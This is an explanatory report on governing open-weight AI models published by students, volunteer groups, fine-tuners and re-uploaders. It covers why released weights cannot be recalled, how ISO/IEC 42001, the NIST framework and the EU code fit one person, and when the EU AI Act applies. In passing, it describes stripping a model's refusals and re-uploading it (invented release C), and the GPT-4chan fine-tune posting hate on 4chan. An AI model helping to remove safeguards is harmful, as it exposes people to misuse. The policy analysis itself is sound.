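# Governing open-weight AI models released by individuals, volunteer groups and fine-tuners

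## Who publishes model weights without a company behind them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is stored as a large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish theirs, usually on a model hub, a website where people upload and download weights. Hugging Face is the largest hub, and Civitai is another. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is an open-weight model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open source" only for releases that also include the training data and code.

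Legislators and standards bodies have written a growing number of rules for managing the risks of AI models, most of them with companies in mind. A company has managers who can sign a policy, staff who can run tests and records that an inspector can ask to see. Many publishers of model weights have none of these. They include doctoral students, hobbyists, groups that exist only on a chat server, and pseudonymous accounts that republish other people's models.

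This raises two separate difficulties. First, there may be no organisation to carry out a duty such as keeping a risk register. Second, nobody can recall weights after publication, whether the publisher is Alibaba or a student. A government could address the first difficulty by forcing every volunteer group to incorporate, but that would not make published models any easier to withdraw.

### Weights and what people do to them

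To train a language model from scratch, a developer starts with random weights, has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text (a token), and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. Developers usually measure this work in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Training a model with 8 billion weights (also called parameters) on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOPs, which is well beyond a private person's budget.

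Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. By the rule of thumb, fine-tuning the same 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, some 150,000 times less than the original run. One data-centre chip can do that in an afternoon. Most of what individuals publish is fine-tuned models because they take so much less compute.

Fine-tuners often leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software combines with the original ones when the model runs. A full-sized correction to a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns would contain nearly 17 million numbers. A typical adapter stores two strips of 4,096 by 16 numbers, about 131,000 in all, whose product is the correction. The adapter file is less than a hundredth of the size of the weights it modifies and is useless without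 them.

Other changes need no training. A person can merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights, for example 60% of one and 40% of the other, and the result often keeps some of the skills of both. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with less precision. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. All of these operations produce derivative models, meaning models made by changing the weights of another. A user who re-uploads an unchanged copy to a new account becomes a new publisher of the same model.

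### Why a published copy stays published

A company that sells access to a closed model can restrict that access later. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article from MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down a user's account. Neither measure works on a downloaded model, because it is stored on the user's own disk, runs without an internet connection and sends no usage data to anyone.

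The publisher can still delete the page on the hub, which stops new downloads from that page. But people keep the copies they have, and any of them can upload the file again under another name. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and somebody leaked the files within about a week. More than three years later, the LLaMA entry in Lambert's timeline of open models links to a copy in an account called huggyllama.

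Correcting a released model is nearly as hard as withdrawing it. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) points out that programmers maintain software continuously, whereas developers release models as fixed outputs of a training run and rarely update them. If a publisher issues a corrected version, the old one still works for everyone who has it. Interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring 2026 report on open-source AI. A regulator who writes to the publisher in the third month is therefore probably writing after most of the copies have been downloaded.

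A large company cannot take back published model weights any more than a student can. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Z.ai has managers and staff, but it could not take the model back.

### Four kinds of releaser

Models from users without any affiliation account for 38.7% of downloads on Hugging Face by the best available count, more than those from any one country's organisations, including the United States' at 27.5%. The figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because old models accumulate millions of unintended automatic downloads. Hugging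 Face puts the share of independent developers at 17% before 2022 and 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%.

Some of these people are individual researchers, and a few are very widely downloaded. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the personal account Bingsu has 5.3% of all downloads and lllyasviel has 4.7%, each slightly more than Facebook's 4.6%. The lllyasviel account belongs to Lvmin Zhang, who was a doctoral student at Stanford when ControlNet, a widely used add-on for steering image generators, came out there. Such researchers usually belong to a university, but the university did not choose to publish the weights and may not know about them.

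Volunteer groups are rarer, since training a model from scratch takes money. EleutherAI is the best-known case. It began in 2020 as an online chat group, and in early 2022 it published GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter language model, about a year before it became a non-profit institute. A cloud company, CoreWeave, supplied the computing power. A group that is not a legal entity may therefore still depend on a sponsor that is one.

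A group that releases a model may no longer be there a year later. Choksi and colleagues collected the records of 1,122,334 models by 247,838 authors on Hugging Face up to December 2024 and found that only 8.5% had attracted even one comment or proposed change. Most models fell out of use quickly, and only a few kept a lasting community. Any duty to monitor a model after release depends on people staying with it, and this evidence suggests that most don't.

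Fine-tuners are the largest group of people who change models. One of the most notorious fine-tunes is GPT-4chan, from 2022. One person made it by further training GPT-J, a model from the volunteer group EleutherAI, on posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. The model reproduced the hatefulness of its data. Its maker then deployed it on the same board, where, Choksi and colleagues note, it generated thousands of posts. EleutherAI had not chosen this use, and the maker had no part in the group's decisions.

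The last group only re-uploads models, mostly after compressing them or converting them to another file format. Longpre and colleagues describe these people, together with the fine-tuners, as a new layer of intermediaries between the developers of base models and users. Among models from the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. The Chinese company DeepSeek had 9.6%.

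Some of the "online organisations" in these statistics have companies behind them, though. LM Studio is a commercial program, and Unsloth, another prolific repackager that Hugging Face calls a community account, is a start-up. Such accounts therefore have somebody to contact, and the download shares overstate how much of the ecosystem has no company behind it.

Software agents have also begun to do some of the uploading. In September 2026, clients that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's fall report. A repository may hold a model, a data set or a small application. An agent works under a person's account, so there is still a human publisher, but that person may never have looked at what the agent uploaded.

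### How many derivative models there are

Hugging Face held 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million at the end of July, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). By 1 December the total had passed 3 million. Nobody has a firm figure for how many of these are derivatives, because Hugging Face relies largely on uploaders to declare which model theirs is based on.

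The best-documented family is Qwen, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its spring report. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, followed by 82,506 for Google's models. It also found that 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives were appearing each day. At that rate the family would have passed 170,000 in early November, which matches the figure 凤凰网 cites from the fall report. Looser definitions give much larger numbers. Hugging Face's spring total rises above 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included, and Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000.

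Most of these models have hardly any users. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of all models on the hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The spring report put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half, so the method of counting evidently matters. On the summer figures, 1.5% is roughly 44,000 repositories. A regulator who covered only popular models would have far less to do than one who tried to reach every uploader. The objection is that downloads are a poor measure of harm, because a person who wants a model for fraud or a cyberattack needs only one copy.

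Documentation is also sparse. Choksi and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 31% of models on the hub specified a licence, 18% documented possible biases and 14% named their training data. Inspectors who asked for these records would usually find that nobody had written them.

### How close open models are to closed ones

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on an index of general ability and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that labs may have reached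 these scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the true frontier.

The gap between open and closed models also varies with the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. The gap is much smaller in software engineering. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.3 and the earlier Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks on the DeepSWE test, against 74% for the leading model. But on a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while most of the open models scored under 10%.

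All the open models in these comparisons come from companies. No volunteer group trains anything close to them. The largest open model from a Chinese laboratory in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻. But an individual can modify such a model the day it appears.

### Three example releases

Three invented releases, labelled A, B and C, give the legal and practical questions something definite to bite on.

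In release A, a doctoral student fine-tunes a company's open 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of text from the student's field and publishes the result on Hugging Face under their real name. The student uses about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, writes a page of documentation and will probably stop looking at the model after graduation.

In release B, some thirty volunteers in several countries train a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch and publish it under the name of their group. The group has a chat server and an account on the hub, but no bank account or legal entity. Training on 2 trillion tokens of text, with computing time from a sponsor, takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 that the European Commission uses as an indicative test for a general-purpose model.

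In release C, a pseudonymous user downloads one of the leading open-weight models, alters it to stop it refusing harmful requests, and uploads the result. *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with such requests, and release C may have used almost no training compute. The only obstacle to using the altered model is its size. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so most people who find the upload cannot run it at home, though anyone willing to rent a server can.

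## What management-system standards require, and how much one person can do

The doctoral student in release A can follow several published texts to manage the model's risks. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems from the two main international standards bodies. The US government has a risk framework, and the European Union has a code of practice with a chapter on the most capable models. Each sets out what an AI management system should contain, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to direct its own conduct.

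All three are voluntary, although companies sign the EU code to show that they comply with binding law (the next section covers who is subject to that law). Voluntary texts still matter because a court or customer may well consult them to judge whether a publisher took reasonable care. But they are a poor standard for judging individuals if no individual could follow them.

### Whether one person counts as an organisation

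Under the wording of ISO/IEC 42001, one person can count as an organisation. The standard, formally titled *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), covers organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. It defines an organisation as a "person or group of people" with its own functions, responsibilities and objectives. A note to the definition lists sole traders first among its examples and includes unincorporated bodies. The definition is not specific to AI. *Organization*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, traces nearly the same wording to the common terms behind all of ISO's management-system standards.

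The definition of "top management" is just as broad, covering the person or group that directs and controls the organisation at the highest level. The student is therefore both the organisation and its top management. The standard also allows for small organisations that have no separate governing body, such as a board.

Release A probably falls within the standard's scope. The standard includes AI developers in its list of roles, and its guidance on deployment mentions shipping a model separately from the software around it. Some doubt remains about whether publishing weights is enough, because the standard covers AI systems and a model is only one part of a system.

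The volunteer group in release B may fit ISO's definition of an organisation less well than the student does. Thirty people on a chat server meet it only if the group has its own responsibilities and authorities. If the group has never settled who decides what, it would have to do that first.

### ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause

Anyone who wants to claim conformity with the standard must meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is identical to the international text.

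Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to work out its role (developer, provider, customer and so on), identify the people its AI affects and what they need, and write down what the management system covers. The student could do this on one page in an afternoon.

Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. These include ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting to top management on how well it works. In release A, the student would do both and, as top management, would report to themselves, which the standard does not forbid.

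Most of the substantive requirements are in clause 6, on planning. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assesses the likelihood and consequences of each risk, and decides how to treat it. A separate impact assessment covers effects on individuals and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. The organisation then compares its chosen measures with the 38 controls in Annex A, the standard's reference list, and produces a "statement of applicability" that gives a reason for including or leaving out each one. One person can do all of this, but the clause also requires the designated management to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. In a company, someone other than the engineer who wants to ship the model usually makes that decision, whereas a student publishing a model alone would be approving their own plan.

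Clause 7 covers support: resources, skills, awareness, communication and documents. Much of it concerns staff. A note in the clause allows the amount of documentation to vary with an organisation's size, the complexity of its processes and the competence of its people. This is the standard's main concession to small organisations, but clauses 4 to 10 still require a document or record at more than fifteen points.

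Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plan and to repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. The organisation must also keep control over outside products that matter to its AI. The student's most important outside product is the company's 8-billion-parameter model. The student can test that model but cannot inspect how the company trained it.

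Clause 9, on evaluation, contains the first requirement that one person cannot meet alone. It requires monitoring, a periodic management review and internal audits, and the organisation must choose its auditors so that the audit is objective and impartial. Nobody can audit their own work impartially, but the standard's definition of an internal audit includes one that an outside party conducts on the organisation's behalf.

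Clause 10, on improvement, requires the organisation to control and correct any fault, deal with the consequences, and remove the cause so that the fault does not happen again.

The Annex A controls add detail, and an organisation may omit some if it can justify doing so. One calls for monitoring, repairs, updates and support once the AI is in operation, and another for event logs, at least while the system is in use. Others require a way for outsiders to report harm and a plan for telling users about incidents. The accompanying guidance suggests a plan for rolling the system back to an earlier version or turning off some features. Some controls make little sense for one person. The guidance on internal complaints, for example, recommends anonymity, qualified staff to receive reports and protection from reprisals.

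The standard formally applies to an individual, but about half of it works in practice. Sole traders already use ISO's other management standards, with an outside auditor supplying the missing independence. That can work for a consultant with paying clients, who has income to cover an audit and a reason to keep the system running for years, but the student has neither. The text also offers little help to a beginner. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals calls it light on detail and expects it to suit organisations that are already building their own frameworks, but not those looking for a complete template.

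### The four functions of the NIST framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is easier for an individual to use. It groups the work into four functions. Govern means building a culture of risk management, with clear policies and accountable leaders. Map means establishing what an AI system is for and what could go wrong. Measure means analysing and testing those risks, and Manage means deciding which ones to address and addressing them. According to the reference summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, the four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

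NIST describes the framework as flexible enough for organisations of all sizes. It has no certificate or pass mark, so a student can use only the parts that fit without making a false claim. Map and Measure suit one person well, because the student can write down the intended users and likely misuses, run tests and keep the results. A companion profile on generative AI, published in July 2024, helps by listing twelve risks to check. One is the risk from other people's components, which in release A means the company's base model.

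The framework's Govern function suits a lone developer poorly because most of it concerns how teams and executives share responsibility. The other functions also include items that one person cannot carry out. Measure calls for regular assessment by people who did not build the system. Manage calls for a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, but no such mechanism exists for downloaded weights.

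NIST is now revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These removals would shorten the list of harms to consider but would not change which tasks need a second person.

### The safety chapter of the EU code

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is by far the most corporate of the three texts. It covers models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this category. The student's fine-tuning run uses about two million times less compute than that, and release B's training run about sixty times less. The independent experts who led the drafting expected only 5 to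 15 providers to fall under these obligations, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. Other providers may choose to sign the chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk into four jobs, and a signatory is presumed to comply if it assigns them as follows. A committee of the supervisory board oversees risk management. Executives such as the head of research own the risks day to day. A different executive, who must not also run research or products, supports and monitors that work. A chief auditor or similar officer, backed by an internal audit team, provides assurance that it is adequate. The signatory must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy "risk culture". One suggested sign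 is an anonymous survey in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns.

Small and mid-sized firms get a lighter version. One member of the supervisory body can handle oversight, one executive can handle support and monitoring, and a periodic check by the supervisory body can replace the audit function. This version still assumes a "management body", which the chapter's glossary defines as a corporate organ appointed under national law. The glossary also provides for different people, or different parts of the body, to carry out the executive and supervisory functions, so the lighter version seems to need a company and at least two people. A signatory could argue for another arrangement, since the chapter lets it divide the jobs to suit its own structure, but an individual would have to rely on that flexibility to meet every one of these requirements.

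The chapter also lets small firms put less detail into the report that each signatory sends to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, and ask the Office for help with monitoring and finding outside evaluators. A signatory of any size may go ahead without a qualified outside evaluator if it finds none after an early and serious search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The concessions based on size apply only to enterprises, though, and someone who publishes models as a hobby may not be one.

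An individual can readily serve as an independent outside evaluator of a company's model under the code. The glossary allows a natural person to fill this role, provided that person does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. The code makes hardly any provision for an individual researcher who publishes a model.

### Which duties one person can carry out

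The three texts overlap heavily, and the duties they set out fall into three groups according to what a person needs to perform them.

| Duties | Examples | One person | A company that has published its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before release | Scope, risk criteria, risk and impact assessment, testing, documentation | Can do them, in shorter form | Can do them |
| Independent checks | Internal audit, outside evaluation, separate approval of the remaining risk | Needs an outsider | Can use its own staff or outsiders |
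| Continuing control of the model | Event logs, rollback, switching off features, withdrawal, recall | Cannot do them | Cannot do them for downloaded copies |

The work before release takes time and some skill, but one person can do it without an organisation. It also has the most effect on an open-weight model, because until release the publisher has the only copy.

Independent checks require a second person, though not necessarily an employee or a company. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an outsider conduct the internal audit, and the EU code lets an individual serve as an outside evaluator. Two students at different universities could therefore review each other's releases. However, nobody is obliged to review someone else's release, and a friend's quick look at the documentation just before publication adds very little.

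The last group depends on the publisher keeping control of the model, and publishers of any size lose that control when they release the weights. For example, a company with 500 employees might publish its weights and learn six months later that the model gives dangerous medical advice. Under clause 10 of the ISO standard, it should control and correct the fault. It can warn its users, and if it also runs the model on its own servers, it can replace that copy the same day. But it has no logs from the downloaded copies and cannot correct them.

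The EU code only partly accounts for the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. Signatories must protect a model's weights against theft only until the weights are publicly available for download, since anyone can get them after that. Yet the same chapter tells signatories to "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary" when its risks turn out to be unacceptable. For an open-weight model, the most a signatory can do is remove its own download.

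A company does have one real advantage after release: it can keep paying attention. It can staff an address for complaints, watch public forums for signs of abuse and keep its files. Under the code, signatories should retain technical documentation for at least ten years after a model reaches the market and report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning about it. Some of the monitoring methods the code suggests, such as collecting user feedback and searching software repositories and social media, work well for open weights. The student could use them too, but will probably stop after graduation. A longer-lived body could continue the monitoring, but it still could not log the model's use, roll it back or recall it.

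A publisher of open weights should therefore do as much of the third group as possible before release. The safety chapter suggests one way to do this, staged access, in which a developer holds back the weights at first and watches how people use the model on its own servers. The chapter also requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to distribute the model. Many current open-weight models would fail this test. A company that ran both checks honestly might sometimes decide not to publish, which is the only decision about an open model that a publisher can fully enforce.

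### What the student could usefully do

A one-person version of these standards for release A would fit on a few pages and take perhaps two or three days. It would start with a paragraph on what the model is for, which base model it came from, who might use it and how someone might misuse it. The student would then write down the conditions for publishing before running any tests, so the results could not influence them.

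The most useful condition compares the fine-tuned model with its parent. The EU code includes a similar comparison for what it calls a "similarly safe or safer model". A signatory can skip some of the work for a new model if it foresees no materially different way for the model to cause serious harm, the model scores no higher than a reference model on relevant tests, and no other known difference would raise the risk. The code accepts only certain reference models, such as those that have been through a full risk assessment or were on the market before the chapter appeared, and the signatory must know a good deal about them. The student may not know enough about the base model to qualify, but can still use the same method of comparison.

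Suppose the student sends the same 500 harmful requests to both models. The company's original refuses 480 and the fine-tuned version refuses 440. The refusal rate has fallen from 96% to 88%, a drop of more than four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Such a drop can happen even when the training text is harmless, because further training can weaken what a model learned earlier. If the student had set a maximum drop of two percentage points in advance, the model would fail. The student can fix this by adding examples of proper refusals to the training data and training again, which takes another afternoon of computing.

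The test protects people who download the model and run it as published, including those who build it into a product without checking it. It does nothing against people who strip out the refusals, which anyone can do with an open model, as the uploader in release C did.

Next the student would find one reviewer and give them the conditions, the results and enough time to rerun some of the tests. A supervisor would be better than nobody, but the student depends on the supervisor too much for the review to count as independent in the EU code's sense, so a researcher at another university would be a better choice. The reviewer's name and opinion, including any disagreement, should go on the model's page. The approval of the remaining risk would then rest on more than the student's own signature.

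The page itself would give the remaining information: the source of the training data, the test results, known weaknesses, uses to avoid and a contact address. ISO's guidance on information for users includes a system's expected lifetime, which here means the date after which the student will stop answering reports. Interest in a typical open model fades within about six weeks, so a promise of six months would cover most of its active life. If a serious fault were found in that time, the student would describe it at the top of the page, remove the download and tell the hub and any known users. The student should not promise to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

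*Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which the AI evaluation group METR has put in the public domain, is a fuller starting point. It is an example of a policy under the EU code, with sections on risk assessment, testing standards and who is responsible for what. The student would have to delete most of the section on responsibilities.

Release B could do more with the same outline, because some of its thirty volunteers will have had no part in the training and could review it. The group would need to agree beforehand that a bad review can stop the release. No voluntary standard would constrain Release C, because its uploader removed the model's refusals on purpose. An honest risk assessment would list the missing refusals, which the student's tests treat as a defect, as the model's main feature.

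## When the EU AI Act treats a person or volunteer group as a provider

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the binding law behind the EU code. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks. Someone who publishes weights is a provider only if they developed the model or had it developed, the model is general-purpose, and they supplied it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Most hobby releases probably don't count as commercial activity, but the exact boundary is unsettled.

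The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they did not change the definition of a provider, the commercial test or either open-source exemption, so guidance from 2025 on these points is still valid.

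### One person can be a provider

The Act defines a provider as a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency "or other body". That covers a student, a company and, in principle, an unincorporated group. The definition applies whether or not the provider charges money, and wherever the provider lives. A developer in Brazil who supplies a model on the EU market has the same duties as one in Berlin and, like any provider outside the EU, must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the model's documentation for ten years and deals with the regulator.

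A provider also supplies the model under its own name or trademark. The definition does not mention pseudonyms, but an account name probably counts, because otherwise anyone could avoid the Act by using a pseudonym.

A provider has to develop the model or have it developed, so people who only re-upload other people's files are not providers. The Act's separate role of distributor covers those who pass on AI systems, but not those who pass on models. Whoever runs the huggyllama account, which hosts a copy of LLaMA, therefore seems to have no role under the Act.

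### When a hobby release is a commercial activity

To be a provider, a person or group must place the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The Act defines making available as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Alibaba, for example, lets people download Qwen weights for free as part of its business.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the first upload of a model to a public hub for download in the EU as an example of placing a model on the market. Read alone, that example would cover every hobbyist who uploads a general-purpose model to Hugging Face, but the Commission adds that its examples depend on the Act's definitions and on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, and that each case needs its own assessment.

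The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and suggests considering how regularly someone supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can meet this test, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, quotes this passage and concludes that the Act is unlikely to cover individual hobbyists, though it says the exact boundary is an open question.

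The same guide cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles) states that supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if its maker does not monetise it. This helps hobbyists, but the rule cannot apply in full to the AI Act, because that Act's open-source exemption for models covers only models that nobody monetises. If releasing such a model were never commercial, its publisher would already be outside the Act and would not need the exemption. Some free releases must therefore count as commercial, and the obvious candidates are those by companies that expect to benefit in other ways.

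The reason for a release therefore matters more than its price. The student in release A publishes one model once and sells nothing, which looks like occasional supply by a hobbyist. That might change if the student founded a start-up and used the model to attract customers.

Release B is harder to classify, even though the volunteers have no bank account. A single free model from a volunteer group probably isn't commercial. But the context would be more business-related if the group published a new version every three months, if some members used the models to win consulting work, or if the sponsor advertised that the volunteers trained in its data centres. Nobody can say how many of these facts it would take to make the release commercial.

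The Act also excludes models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Under the generous reading in the Hugging Face guide, this covers models whose developers mainly want to release a scientific artefact, particularly in universities and non-profit organisations. The word "sole" makes that reading risky. A doctoral student who publishes a model for other researchers has a good case, but a licence that permits anyone to build products with the model weakens it. The Act separately excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market.

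A publisher outside the EU might instead try to keep its model off the EU market. The guidelines cover the case where a model is first supplied outside the EU and another firm later builds it into a product for Europe. That firm becomes the model's provider if the original developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. A volunteer group could write such an exclusion into its licence, but this would cut off European users, and the licence would probably no longer count as open source.

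### Which member of a group is the provider

If a developer uploads a model to a repository hosted by someone else, such as Hugging Face, the Commission treats the developer, rather than the host, as the provider.

For a collaboration, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, and sometimes the collaboration itself. Their example is a collaboration for which different people or organisations develop a model. Release B is similar, except that its volunteers are both the developers and the collaboration. The Commission gives no test for who counts as a coordinator. In release B, it could be the person who negotiated the computing time, the one who ran the training or the one who controls the hub account, and these may be three people in three countries. The sponsor is a less likely candidate because it neither directed the work nor published the model under its own name.

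The Act allows for providers with no legal personality. When the Commission asks such a provider for information or access to a model, the persons authorised to represent it "by law or by their statutes" must respond. A group organised on a chat server has no statutes, and whether national law would give it a representative depends on the legal status of informal groups in each country. The Commission would probably look for a coordinator because it needs someone to contact.

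Even if thirty people contributed equally, one of them could become personally responsible for the model's paperwork because they had the password. A group can reduce the uncertainty about who is responsible by agreeing in writing, before release, who will act as coordinator.

### The compute test, worked for release B

The Act defines general-purpose models by their abilities, which are difficult to measure, so the Commission relies mainly on compute. A model meets the Commission's indicative test if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of models with about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

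For ordinary language models the guidelines adopt the usual rule of thumb, six times parameters times tokens. The six comes from counting operations. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much again. For release B the result is:

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP

The group is over the line by about half. It would have stayed under if it had stopped training at 1.28 trillion tokens.

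The group could check this figure against the sponsor's records, since the guidelines also accept an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one example, the Commission assumes 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip and 50% utilisation. On those figures, release B took about 88,000 chip-hours, or 64 chips running for eight weeks. At two dollars an hour, that would cost around $175,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a sponsor.

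The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. Reducing release B's figure by 30% still leaves 1.09 × 10^23, which is above the threshold. The group can leave out abandoned test runs and evaluations, because for models without systemic risk only the compute that directly updated the model's weights counts.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. In its own examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22, while one with only 600 million parameters exceeds it at 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on far more text. The threshold is only indicative. A model above it that does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, is not general-purpose, and an unusually capable model below it can be. Release B writes text on any subject, so the exclusion for narrow models does not apply to it.

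The Commission's consultation draft set a lower threshold. The Commission explains in a footnote that the smaller reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which trained them only for research, and that it considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This suggests that the Commission did not have volunteers in mind. But it excluded them by raising the threshold, which any group with a generous enough sponsor can still cross.

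Release A falls outside the test for a different reason. Under the Commission's indicative rule, a fine-tuner becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original model's training compute, and the student would have needed tens of thousands of times more compute to reach that threshold.

Publishers of narrower models have fewer duties. *Recital 89* relieves people who release open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models from duties towards the firms that build on them. It only encourages them to follow common documentation practices, such as writing model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany models on a hub.

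### What the open-source exemption waives

If release B did count as commercial, its provider would have some or all of the following duties, depending on whether the release qualified for the open-source exemption.

| Duty | Open-source model | Any other model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Waived | Applies |
| Give documentation to firms that build the model into their products | Waived | Applies |
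| Appoint a representative, if based outside the EU | Waived | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |

The Commission kept the last two duties because published weights reveal little about the data used to train them. EU law lets people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder opts out, and a provider's copyright policy must in particular cover how it will identify and respect those opt-outs. If the volunteers used web pages that somebody else had collected, they would need to find out whether the collector had identified and respected opt-outs. The training summary must follow a template from the AI Office. Both duties are manageable for a group that kept a list of its data sources but very hard for one that didn't. Missing lists may be common,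 since few models on the hub name their training data.

None of the five duties requires the group to find out whether its model is dangerous. The technical documentation must include the results of any evaluation, but the Act requires risk assessment only for models with systemic risk. Even if the Commission enforced every rule that applies to release B, the volunteers could publish a model that gives detailed help with fraud, as long as they respected copyright while training it.

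### Licence, documentation and money

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The guidelines rule out licences that limit use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbid redistribution, require special permission above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence. They allow narrow safety restrictions that are proportionate to a serious risk. The Hugging Face guide lists Apache 2.0 and MIT, two common software licences, as likely to qualify, and Meta's Llama 3-8B among the models that don't qualify.

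A permissive licence is the safer choice for anyone who is unsure whether their release counts as a commercial activity. A non-commercial licence seems natural for a hobby project and may help to show that the release was not commercial. But if the Commission disagreed, the group would have given up the exemption. It would then have to provide the full documentation and, if its provider lived outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

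The provider must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. Someone who uploads only the weights does not qualify.

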